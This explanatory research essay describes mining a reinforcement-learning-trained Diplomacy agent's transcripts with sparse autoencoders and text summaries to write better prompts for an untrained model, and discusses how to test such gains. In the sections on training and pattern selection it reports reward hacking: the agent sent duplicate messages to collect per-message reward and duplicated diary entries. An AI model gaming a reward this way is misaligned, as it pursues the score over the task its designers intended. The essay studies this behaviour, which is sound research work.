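# Turning features found inside a model into better prompts for an untrained agent, and testing whether the gain is real

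## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning improves a language model at a task by changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Part of the change shows in what the model writes afterwards. If someone describes the new behaviour in plain words and adds the description to the prompt of a model without this training, does that model improve too? In the most direct trial so far, Yan, Yu and colleagues (*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a Qwen3 model to play the board game Diplomacy and searched the transcripts for behaviour that grew more common during training. They then added ten of these patterns, such as building alliances around a shared enemy and issuing clear ultimatums, to the prompt of a Qwen3 model without the training. Each pattern was illustrated with three excerpts. The untrained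 model's average score was 14.2% higher with the addition than without it.

Here the "trained agent" is the model that went through reinforcement learning on the task, and the "untrained agent" is the one that receives the new prompt. "Untrained" means only that it had no training on this task; Qwen3 could already write, reason and follow instructions.

### The game

Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer devised in 1954 and first sold in 1959, is a war game without dice. Seven players each run one power on a map of Europe in 1901. Thirty-four provinces contain supply centres, and a power may keep as many armies and fleets as it has centres, so it grows by capturing them. Players begin each turn by negotiating, in public or in private, and no promise is binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. All units are equally strong, and an attack succeeds only with more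 support than the defender has, so a power benefits from its neighbours' help and can be hurt if they lie. A player with 18 centres at the end of a year wins.

Players call the version with free negotiation "full-press". Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built the software that lets ordinary language models play it, by turning the board into text and the model's replies into orders. Their software also reduces a game to one number:

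$$\text{Score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + SC + \mathbf{1}_{\text{winner}}\,(Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

$Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the year of elimination or the last year of play, whichever comes first, and $SC$ is the number of supply centres at that point. The last term gives an outright winner more points for winning earlier. Years are counted from 1900, so in a game that stops in 1925, France scores 25 + 12 = 37 if it survives with 12 centres and 25 + 18 + 5 = 48 if it wins in 1920 with 18.

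### What reinforcement learning changes

The training procedure is a loop. The model produces several responses to a prompt, a program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the Diplomacy case a "response" was a trajectory, the full record of one attempt at the game with its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Yan and colleagues ran the game in groups of sixteen from identical conditions and compared each trajectory's total reward $R$ with the average of its group:

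$$A(\tau_i) = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R(\tau_j)$$

A positive $A$ makes the choices in that trajectory more likely next time, and a negative $A$ makes them less likely. The reward was one point for each supply centre gained, minus one for each lost, with some smaller terms, including 0.02 points for each message during movement phases. The procedure does not distinguish good play from anything else that raises the total reward. The trained agent began to send duplicate messages, which is an example of reward hacking, or earning reward through behaviour the designers did not want. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Behaviours that changed during training therefore did not necessarily help the agent play better.

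Research on mathematics gives some reason to think a prompt could reproduce part of the useful effect of training. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning. At every position in the original model's answers, they checked which next token (a word or piece of a word) each version ranked first. The two versions disagreed at only 1 to 4% of positions, and there the trained model's choice was on average about second in the original model's ranking. When the researchers substituted the trained model's choice at just those positions, the original model matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. Random substitutions gave no improvement. These results suggest that training mostly selects among things the model could already do, and a good instruction might push the selection the same way.

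The account may not apply to Diplomacy. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a particular film quotation. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never did. But they found that training with a reward for partial progress can teach behaviour that the original model almost never showed. The Diplomacy reward gives credit for each centre, so it is closer to the partial-credit case. Some of the trained agent's gains may therefore be new skill, which a prompt can describe but may not supply to an untrained agent.

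### Prompts and scaffolds

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give a notation that keeps the movable parts of an AI system apart. A system is $\Phi = (M, C, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{Y})$, where $M$ is a set of language-model modules, $C$ is the control flow that connects them, and $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ are the formats of input and output. Each module is in turn

$$M_i = (\pi_i, \theta_i, \mathcal{X}_i, \mathcal{Y}_i)$$

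with $\theta_i$ its weights and $\pi_i$ its system prompt: the standing instructions it reads before it acts. The prompt can include demonstrations, excerpts of behaviour for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning changes $\theta$. The Diplomacy trial changed $\pi$ and left $\theta$ alone.

$C$ is roughly what engineers call the scaffold, the program around a model, including its tools, memory, control loop and checks. The Diplomacy agent had tools for listing legal orders, sending messages and keeping a diary. Duffy and colleagues' software also retries when a model returns a malformed order, and if that fails it tells the unit to hold. A pattern from the transcripts could go into either the prompt or the scaffold. For example, if the trained agent submits fewer illegal orders, a designer can write "check that your orders are legal" in the prompt, or add code that rejects illegal orders.

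### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Single entries in the list seldom mean anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ entries, the encoder computes $m$ entries, with $m$ much larger than $d$:

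$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then computes an approximation of the original, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ to keep $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to $\mathbf{x}$, with a penalty on the total size of $\mathbf{z}$ that keeps most entries at zero. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a feature. In the Diplomacy case, $d$ was 5,376 and $m$ was about 262,000. The SAE came from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection released for Google's Gemma 3 models. It uses a variant of ReLU called JumpReLU, which sets to zero everything below a learned threshold instead of everything below zero.

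In a toy version, the activation has two numbers, and the three features are talk of alliance, threats of force, and royal titles. The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the offsets are zero.

| Text being read | $\mathbf{x}$ | $W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}$ | $\mathbf{z}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "our alliance" | (3, 0) | (3, 0, −3) | (3, 0, 0) |
| "our alliance will crush them" | (3, 2) | (3, 2, −5) | (3, 2, 0) |
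| "His Imperial Majesty" | (−2, −2) | (−2, −2, 4) | (0, 0, 4) |

If the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−½, −½), the decoder recovers all three activations exactly. Three features fit into two numbers because they are rarely all active together. The scheme fails when the wrong two are active at once. For example, alliance at strength 3 plus royal titles at strength 4 gives $\mathbf{x}$ = (1, −2), which the encoder turns into (1, 0, 1), so both features get a strength of 1 instead of 3 and 4.

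The SAE outputs only numbers, so researchers label a feature by showing a language model some passages that activate it and asking for a description. This step is called autointerp. Many features track a recognisable concept, but not all do.

The model whose activations go into the SAE need not be the model that wrote the text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, feed documents from any source to one "reader model" and keep each feature's highest value across the document. The three passages in the table, taken as one document, would give (3, 2, 4). Yan and colleagues similarly used Gemma 3 to read Diplomacy transcripts written by Qwen3. The features in this case are therefore inside the reader, and they describe the trained agent's text rather than its weights. A person or another language model could notice whatever they pick up by reading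 the same text.

### Why anyone would try it

Adding text to a prompt is attractive because it costs almost nothing up front, whereas the Diplomacy training cost about $30,000. In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team had a model compare its better and worse attempts at 100 mathematics problems and write down lessons, which the team then added to its prompt. This cost about $18 and raised DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus's score on the AIME 2025 competition problems from 67.9% to 73.3%. The reinforcement learning runs the team lists for comparison cost $10,000 or more.

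Those runs improved performance much more, though. On AIME 2024, lessons in the prompt raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters from 29.1% to 33.5%, while reinforcement learning raised that of a Qwen2.5 model of the same size from 29.6% to 67.0%. Prompts also add computation to each query. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an improved prompt increased the tokens used per query by about 32%, mainly because the agent retrieved more material. Mining a trained agent's transcripts doesn't avoid the expense of training, because the agent must be trained before there are transcripts to mine. The saving comes from reusing the lessons, for instance on a model whose weights the user cannot change.

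The other motive comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers can easily produce a description of a feature that sounds right, but showing that the description is useful is much harder. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge findings partly by the decisions they make possible outside interpretability research, and should test the proposed action themselves. A prompt is an easy way to run such a test. Yan and colleagues had reason to want one because, in their user studies, some patterns that looked interesting and helpful made people worse at telling early transcripts from late ones.

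### Four claims

Someone who sees a higher score after changing the prompt might draw four conclusions: that the longer prompt raises the score, that the mined content causes the rise, that finding this content required internal features, and that the gain holds on other tasks. Each could be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

The evidence for the longer prompt comes from comparing two arms, or experimental conditions, one with the standard prompt and one with the rules added. Everything else stays the same, including the model, the opponents and the power it plays. There must also be enough games to rule out luck, which is hard because Diplomacy's results vary so much. Yan and colleagues made this comparison. Duffy and colleagues had already shown that wording can matter a great deal in this game. They noticed that models wasted turns holding still, so they rewrote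 the prompt to urge attack, working by hand rather than drawing the advice from a trained agent. The new prompt included the line "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards". Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, went from three wins in ten games as France to nine in ten.

A gain can be credited to the mined content only if the mined rules also beat a placebo prompt, tested in a further arm, that matches them in length, headings and number of excerpts but leaves out the patterns. The text added in the Diplomacy trial also contained other things that might help by themselves: an assurance that these behaviours are associated with success, thirty samples of diplomatic writing, and a specific opening for France. The Youtu-Agent Team ran a similar control, asking the model to make up, without any practice, as many lessons as it had learned from the 100 problems. The invented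 lessons scored 67.3% on AIME 2025, slightly below the 67.9% with no lessons at all. In that experiment, at least, having more advice in the prompt did not account for the gain.

To test fairly whether internal features were necessary, a language model would summarise the same transcripts without an SAE, the same number of patterns would be written up in the same format, and the two prompts' scores would be compared. Orgad and colleagues ask for this kind of comparison when they object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another. Text-only methods can be strong competitors. GEPA, a prompt optimiser built by Agrawal and colleagues, uses no internal features; a language model reads trajectories, diagnoses what went wrong and revises the prompt. Across six tasks, GEPA beat reinforcement learning by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer attempts. The Diplomacy prompt may also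 not have come from the SAE alone. Yan and colleagues describe all ten of its patterns as products of the SAE, but two of them, hostility to Germany and calculated risk-taking, match hypotheses that their appendix lists under text summaries and are missing from its SAE list.

Testing the claim about other tasks requires trials on material that was not used to find or choose the patterns. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* measures the gain on the questions used to select a prompt, measures it again on separate topics, and treats the difference as a sign of how much the prompt overfits the selection questions. For Diplomacy, the closest test would be to play another power on the same board, and a harder one would be to use another negotiation game or a different model. Some of the ten patterns could plausibly transfer, such as offering a specific concession in return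 for a specific commitment. But pressing Germany from the first turn is advice for France, which borders Germany, and would be of little use to Turkey.

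## Mining features from a trained agent's transcripts

### The training runs

The SAE patterns in the Diplomacy prompt come from a single successful training run. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters and was the most capable open-weight model their outside training provider offered. They kept its original weights fixed and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's output.

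The method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). At every step the model played 8 groups of 16 games, 128 in all, and within a group the other six players had the same random seed. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to increase the average of the $N$ trajectories' advantages $A$ (reward minus the group's average), each scaled by how much more or less probable its trajectory has become:

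$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\tau_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau_i)}\,A(\tau_i)$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the trajectory's probability under the adjusted weights and $p_{\text{old}}$ its probability under the weights that produced it. Many GRPO runs also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. This one didn't, so nothing discouraged odd prose as long as it didn't lower the reward. The trained agent came to write like a Napoleonic emperor, switch languages mid-conversation and produce corrupted text, though none of these habits has an obvious use in capturing supply centres.

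The reward had these terms:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Supply centre gained | +1.0 |
| Supply centre lost | −1.0 |
| Each centre held above the starting number | +0.2 |
| Message sent in a movement phase | +0.02 |
| Message sent in a retreat or adjustment phase | −0.05 |
| Malformed tool call | −0.1 |

Fifty messages in movement phases therefore earned as much as one captured centre, and the agent had up to 40 turns in each phase to send them. The reward had no term for keeping a promise, forming an alliance or winning outright. Games stopped after ten phases, which cover only the first few game years, so the transcripts mostly record openings and early negotiation.

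Yan and colleagues ran the procedure twice for 25 steps, producing 3,200 trajectories per run. One run kept improving and the other levelled off. The clearest difference was that only the agent in the improving run learned to use the tool that ends a phase. An SAE feature for that tool call began to differ between the runs at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged. At least part of what the successful agent learned, then, was how to operate the software rather than how to conduct diplomacy, and a designer could supply that with a sentence in the prompt or a few lines of code in the scaffold.

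### Scoring the features

For most of the analysis, the researchers used 900 trajectories from the good run, drawing six groups at random from each step and six trajectories from each group. They cut each trajectory, about 50,000 tokens long, into windows of 1,024 tokens starting 512 tokens apart, which made nearly a hundred windows per trajectory. Gemma 3 27B, the reader model, processed each window, and the SAE converted the activations at layer 31, the middle of the model, into features. For each token, the researchers kept up to 100 of the most active features out of 262,000, for a total of about six billion values.

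They then kept only the values on the agent's own output: its reasoning, messages, diary entries and tool calls. Without this step, a feature for lists of French provinces would grow more active over training because a stronger agent holds more provinces for the game to list. The separation is imperfect because Gemma's activations on the agent's words also depend on earlier text in the window, which may include the state of the board.

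The short window's larger drawback is that it separates related events. If France promises in spring to leave Burgundy empty and marches in that autumn, the promise and the betrayal will usually fall in different windows, so no feature can respond to both together. The method works better for patterns that appear within a few paragraphs, such as a tone, a phrase or a type of offer.

Each feature now has thousands of values per trajectory, and these have to become one number. If $z_t$ is the feature's value at token $t$ and $T$ is the set of tokens the agent wrote, the four options were:

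| Method | Value for the trajectory |
|---|---|
| Binary | 1 if any $z_t > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Maximum | $\max_{t \in T} z_t$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{\lvert T \rvert}\sum_{t \in T} z_t$ |
| Sum | $\sum_{t \in T} z_t$ |

Yan and colleagues correlated each feature's four summaries with the training step in two ways, which gave eight scores per feature. Spearman correlation uses only the rank order of the values. The isotonic method fits the best curve that moves in one direction only, so it also accounts for the size of the changes.

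### A worked example

Suppose a feature responds to royal titles, and six trajectories from different points in training look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Training step | Tokens written by the agent | Summed activation | Mean per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 40 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 60 | 6.0 |
| 15 | 12,000 | 48 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 70 | 3.5 |
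| 25 | 24,000 | 108 | 4.5 |

From smallest to largest, the sums rank 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, 6, while the steps rank 1 to 6. The differences $d$ between the two sets of ranks are 1, −1, 1, −1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 4. With $n = 6$ trajectories, Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{24}{210} \approx 0.89$$

The strong apparent trend toward royal titles arises because this agent writes more late in training, not because it uses titles at a higher rate. The means rank 5, 1, 6, 3, 2, 4, so the squared differences add up to 40 and $\rho$ falls to −0.14. The binary version would be 1 in all six cases and show no trend.

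The real data may contain the same effect. About 60% of the features correlate positively with training step. Longer transcripts alone could cause this, and an agent that earns points for messages has a reason to write more. Even so, the sum with Spearman correlation yielded the highest share of patterns that passed later tests. The researchers kept all eight scores because different methods tended to find different features.

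A feature can also correlate with training by chance. Of the 720 possible orderings of six values, 12 (one in sixty) give a correlation of 0.89 or more, so among 262,000 features with no connection to training, about 4,400 would reach that level. A sample of 900 trajectories makes such coincidences much rarer, but it is less informative than 900 independent observations because the 36 trajectories from each step come from the same version of the weights and share its quirks. All 25 versions also come from one run, so the data cannot separate the general effects of training on Diplomacy from effects specific to that run.

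### From features to hypotheses

A high score doesn't show what a feature represents, so in the autointerp step a language model was given text that activated the feature and wrote a description of the words, their contexts, and what they might reveal about the agent. For example, feature 4866 responds to possessive pronouns such as "our" and "your" in messages about alliances. The suggested interpretation is that the agent uses them to present a deal as a partnership. Feature 20338 responds to the word "fundamental" both in complaints about system errors and in talk of the foundations of an alliance, which shows that one feature can mix two unrelated behaviours.

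The model also rated each feature from 1 to 5 on the coherence of its words, the coherence of its contexts and its "interestingness". The researchers dropped features that scored below 3 for interestingness. A 5 meant the feature revealed a software bug, a failure or a significant learned behaviour, and a 1 meant it was about punctuation or formatting. A fault in the game software could therefore score as high as a winning tactic. The filter is useful for understanding a training run, but it was not designed to find good advice.

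Yan and colleagues found that the remaining features were often uninteresting or impossible to act on individually, even with a correct description. They therefore had a language model sort the described features into four to eight themes, a method they call Meta-Autointerp. In the prompt, they told the model to keep rising and falling features apart, cite specific words, and write each theme as a hypothesis that an observer could use to tell early text from late. The resulting groups are the meta-features. One combines four features related to Napoleon and empire, two of which, for "empire" and for royal titles, rise sharply at step 13. An appendix lists twelve hypotheses from this process. Eleven describe behaviour that grew more common, including ultimatums, formal non-aggression pacts and garbled text, and one describes a fall in tool errors.

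The grouping prompt included a sample answer with the theme "Alliance-Building Language". This may have steered the model toward diplomatic themes and away from duller ones, such as ending a phase correctly.

To check the features, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 20 to 50 keywords for each and counted them in the agent's messages and diary entries. The counts rose and fell closely with the activations. For these features, at least, the SAE was tracking something present in the text, which a word count could also track once a person knew which words to count.

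### The methods behind the pipeline

The basic method comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks. The method converts each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a small SAE on the embeddings. Lasso, a regression method, then selects the features that best predict the outcome, and a language model describes them.

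They also worked out how much can go wrong between a feature and its description. Let $Y$ be the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, let $Z$ record whether the feature is active in a text, and let $\hat{Z}$ record whether the text fits the description. The predictive value of the feature is

$$S(Z) = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\bigr|$$

and $S(\hat{Z})$ is defined in the same way. They prove that

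$$S(\hat{Z}) \;\ge\; S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-\min\{\text{recall},\,\text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\,\Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

Here precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active. For example, suppose 70% of the excerpts with a feature come from late in training, against 40% of those without it, so that $S(Z) = 0.30$. Suppose precision is 90%, recall is 80%, and the feature and the described behaviour are each absent from 95% of excerpts. Then $\delta$ is about 0.21, and the formula guarantees only that the description's predictive value is at least 0.09. The actual loss may be much smaller. But a prompt contains the description, not the feature, so a loose description can make a good feature much less useful.

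Movva and colleagues generate three descriptions per feature, test each on 200 texts and keep the most accurate. They tried the method on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, with 20 hypotheses for each. On texts held back from the search, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with 24 for the best of three rival methods. The analysis of the speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29. A rival method that repeatedly asks a language model to propose and check hypotheses took almost ten hours and cost $11.02 on a smaller sample of speeches.

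The Diplomacy pipeline differs from this recipe in two ways that matter for a prompt. Lasso considers all the features together, so it tends to drop redundant ones. Yan and colleagues scored each feature separately, which lets near-duplicates through and makes the grouping step more necessary. Movva and colleagues also trained their SAE on the texts they were studying, whereas the Gemma SAE is general-purpose and may have no feature for a manoeuvre specific to Diplomacy. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) builds on the recipe by selecting features while accounting for other variables that the researcher names. Including the amount of text the agent wrote as one of these variables could help with the problem of longer transcripts.

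The other half of the design, a general reader model for text from any source, follows Jiang and colleagues. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with an SAE of about 65,000 features, and compared collections of text by the share of documents in which each feature appeared. Their closest precedent for the Diplomacy work is a comparison of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, on the same 1,000 prompts. They looked for features that became more frequent with each generation, had a language model describe them again, and checked the descriptions against the responses. Newer models discussed trade-offs in more of their answers, and from GPT-4.1 onward they began to end with personalised offers of further help. Much of the Diplomacy method is the same, but it compares training steps instead of model generations.

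Jiang and colleagues also found that SAE features can pick up what a text does as well as what it is about. When they searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a passage about loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. This is useful in Diplomacy, where the agent never says that it is sending duplicate messages. *Position* (2025) makes a general case for this use of SAEs, arguing that many other tools can act on a concept someone has already named, but few can list the concepts nobody thought to look for.

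### Summaries instead of features

Yan and colleagues ran a second search that used no SAE. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each trajectory phase by phase, cutting it from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000 and including exact quotations from messages and diary entries. It then condensed the 36 summaries from each training step into one report of about 10,000 tokens on common patterns, new behaviours and the differences between the best and worst games. Claude Opus 4.5 read 50 of these reports and proposed 14 hypotheses about what changed during training.

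The fifty reports covered 36 games each, for a total of 1,800 games, twice the SAE sample. Since each run had 25 steps, the summaries apparently covered the failed run as well as the successful one. The two searches therefore did not use quite the same material, which makes it harder to compare the methods.

The summaries showed patterns across whole games. The agent was eliminated early less often, took more risks in its openings, concentrated on attacking Germany, and proposed peace shortly before attacking. A 1,024-token window tends to miss patterns like the last one. The SAE search found habits that were more local, such as imperial role-play, treaty vocabulary and the agent correcting its own reasoning mid-thought. A prompt writer can therefore get more strategy from the summaries and more phrasing from the features.

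Condensing perhaps 90 million tokens to half a million depends heavily on the summarising model's judgement, and the instructions can influence the result. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 included a sample hypothesis about an aggressive tone, "frequently issuing ultimatums and rejecting demands". One of the hypotheses the model returned describes a defiant tone, "including issuing ultimatums and rejecting demands". The agent may have behaved this way, since the SAE search also found ultimatums, but a hypothesis so close to the sample is weak evidence that the summaries revealed the behaviour.

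### The reader's features and the agent's own

Because the features in the Diplomacy study are Gemma's, they can reflect only what Qwen3 wrote. If training changed how Qwen3 weighs a threat but the change doesn't show in its reasoning, messages or orders, this method cannot find it. Researchers also can't switch on Gemma's "ultimatum" feature inside Qwen3 to see whether Qwen3 plays better, so they can try out such a pattern only by describing it in words.

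But the method needs only the agent's transcripts, so it would work even if the agent's weights were secret. McDougall and colleagues have already released SAEs for the reader, covering every layer of Gemma 3 models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The choice of size and layer seems to matter little. When Yan and colleagues added features from two smaller Gemma models and from two other layers of the 27-billion-parameter one, a similar share of patterns passed their tests across sizes and layers.

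The alternative is to compare the trained agent's own activations before and after training. An ordinary SAE is a poor tool for that because, as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains, it learns features for one set of activations, and they cannot show which concepts another version of the model shares. A crosscoder solves the problem by learning one set of features for both versions. If $\mathbf{a}^{O}$ and $\mathbf{a}^{T}$ are the original and trained models' activations on the same token, it computes

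$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W^{O}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{a}^{O} + W^{T}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{a}^{T} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\bigr)$$

and then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate decoder. The size of a feature's weights in each decoder shows how much each model uses it:

$$\text{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert W^{T}_{\text{dec},k}\rVert_1}{\lVert W^{O}_{\text{dec},k}\rVert_1 + \lVert W^{T}_{\text{dec},k}\rVert_1}$$

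A value near 1 means that only the trained model uses the feature, a value near 0 means that only the original does, and 0.5 means that both use it equally.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied this to two Qwen models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. One copy of each was trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions. Supervised fine-tuning created many features specific to the trained model, while reinforcement learning created few and left most features near 0.5. The paper also compared five checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from each kind of training. Under reinforcement learning, the 50 most distinctive features changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until late in training. This turnover may be an artifact, because the comparison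 relies on separately trained crosscoders whose features need not correspond, though the same procedure found high overlap for supervised fine-tuning. If the turnover is real, a search for steady trends, like the one in Diplomacy, would miss behaviour that appears for a few steps and then disappears.

Shi and colleagues also had access to the model's activations, so they could test directly whether features affected the answers. They took questions from five benchmarks outside mathematics that the original model got wrong and the trained one got right, and looked for features more active in the trained model on all five benchmarks. They found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Setting these features to zero in the trained models turned 14% to 46% of the right answers wrong. Forcing them to a high value in the original models turned 12.5% to 56% of the wrong answers right.

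The second result is less impressive than it looks. On a question with four options, a model that switches from a wrong answer to another option at random will be right a third of the time. Several of the gains are close to that level, so amplifying arbitrary features would be a useful comparison.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) takes a related approach and trains one SAE per layer on activations from both the original model and every checkpoint. Adding the features it identified to the original model's activations recovered about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. This agrees with Akgül and colleagues' finding that training mostly selects among things the model could already do. The result is encouraging for attempts to get a similar effect from a prompt, but it doesn't show that a prompt would be enough. Adding a feature directly changes the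 model's internal state at a strength the researcher chooses, and an instruction may not produce the same state.

This work requires the weights of both versions, the computing power to run them on the same text, and a newly trained crosscoder or SAE. Following the change over time also requires saved checkpoints. This is a large project for a model the size of Qwen3-235B. The effects of training on a single game may also be harder to study because the training may change the model only narrowly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a modified crosscoder for such cases.

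Some findings from inside a model would be easy to put into a prompt. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) used a crosscoder to find features that affect whether a reasoning model writes "wait", which often comes just before it reconsiders. The Diplomacy pipeline found a similar habit in Qwen3's reasoning from the text alone, and any model can read the instruction "stop and check your reasoning". Shi and colleagues deliberately isolated features that did not depend on particular words or tasks, and these may be much harder to translate into a prompt. Such a feature can improve a model's answers without corresponding to any advice a person could write down.

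## Choosing which patterns are worth putting in a prompt

The mining step finds patterns that changed during training, but a prompt writer needs ones that make an agent play better. Yan and colleagues chose the patterns for their prompts mainly from meta-features that rose with training step and helped judges tell late transcripts from early ones. A pattern can meet both conditions and still be useless or harmful as advice.

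### Why a rising pattern need not help

Anything that drifts in one direction during a training run correlates with training step. In the Diplomacy run, 60% of SAE features rose, which is far too many for each to be a useful habit. Only one run succeeded, so nobody can check which of those features would rise again.

GRPO can spread useless habits because it scores each trajectory only as a whole. If the best few games in a group of sixteen happen to contain imperial flourishes, the update makes the flourishes more likely along with the moves that won the centres. These chance effects should partly cancel out over a long run, but this run had only 25 steps.

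Corrupted text is the clearest example of a pattern that became more common as the agent improved but doesn't belong in a prompt. Yan and colleagues label it "likely a negative pattern" in their list of hypotheses. Coalition building also became more common, so the trend alone doesn't distinguish the two. A reader can rule out corrupted text only because it is obviously bad, and the harm is much harder to see in an arrogant tone or frequent ultimatums.

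The duplicate messages and diary entries are a subtler case. Yan and colleagues found the duplicate diary entries by hand while investigating an SAE feature for duplicate messages, and simple searches for repeated text confirmed both trends. They interpret the diary entries as reward hacking that spread from the rewarded messages to a similar, unrewarded action. Another possible explanation is that the two habits occurred in the same games and shared the same advantage. Either way, an instruction to repeat messages and diary entries would waste an untrained agent's turns, since the game score doesn't count messages.

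Research on mathematics suggests that such by-products can make up most of what a feature search finds. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracked features across 13 checkpoints of a small Qwen model. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas, while features for the objects and units in the problems shrank. The model's accuracy rose from 5% to 17.5% under a grader that required a set answer format, but rose much less under one that didn't. About 86% of the growth in features came in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. A prompt based on the features from this run would mostly explain how to lay out an answer, which would help with the strict grader but do little elsewhere.

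Training can change a model's behaviour in ways that seem useful even when the reward carries no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems. Researchers dispute the cause. One explanation is that the training algorithm amplifies habits the model already had, and another is that the model had seen the test problems before.

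A second training run with random rewards would be a good control for Diplomacy, but it would take about as much compute as the first. The failed run already exists and can serve as a substitute, because a pattern that rose in both runs is unlikely to explain why only one succeeded. In an additional analysis, Yan and colleagues subtracted each feature's average in the failed run from its average in the successful one and searched for trends in the difference. This removes drift common to both runs, but it can't separate the causes of success from other differences between the two runs, such as the failed agent's inability to end a phase.

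### Comparing games from the same step and group

A better filter compares the more and less successful games within a single group. These games come from the same version of the weights, so the differences between them cannot be due to the training step. The other six players also start from the same random seed, although their play will diverge once France acts differently.

The following invented example has two groups of four games, one from early in training and one from late:

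| Step | Game | Threats | Specific offers | Centres gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | C | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | D | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 20 | E | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | F | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | G | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | H | 8 | 2 | 3 |

Threats rise from an average of 2.5 per game to 8.5 at step 20, while offers stay at 2.5. A search for trends would therefore select threats and ignore offers. Ranking all eight games by success and comparing the top four with the bottom four gives the same result, because the top four are all from step 20.

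Within the groups, the result is reversed. For each group $g$, take the average count $\bar{x}$ in the better half of the games, subtract the average in the worse half, and then average over the $G$ groups:

$$D = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\bar{x}_{g}^{\,\text{high}} - \bar{x}_{g}^{\,\text{low}}\right)$$

For threats, the difference is 2 − 3 = −1 at step 5 and 8 − 9 = −1 at step 20, so $D = -1$. For offers, the differences are +1 and +2, so $D = 1.5$. In this example the agent threatened more as it improved, but at each step the games with fewer threats went better.

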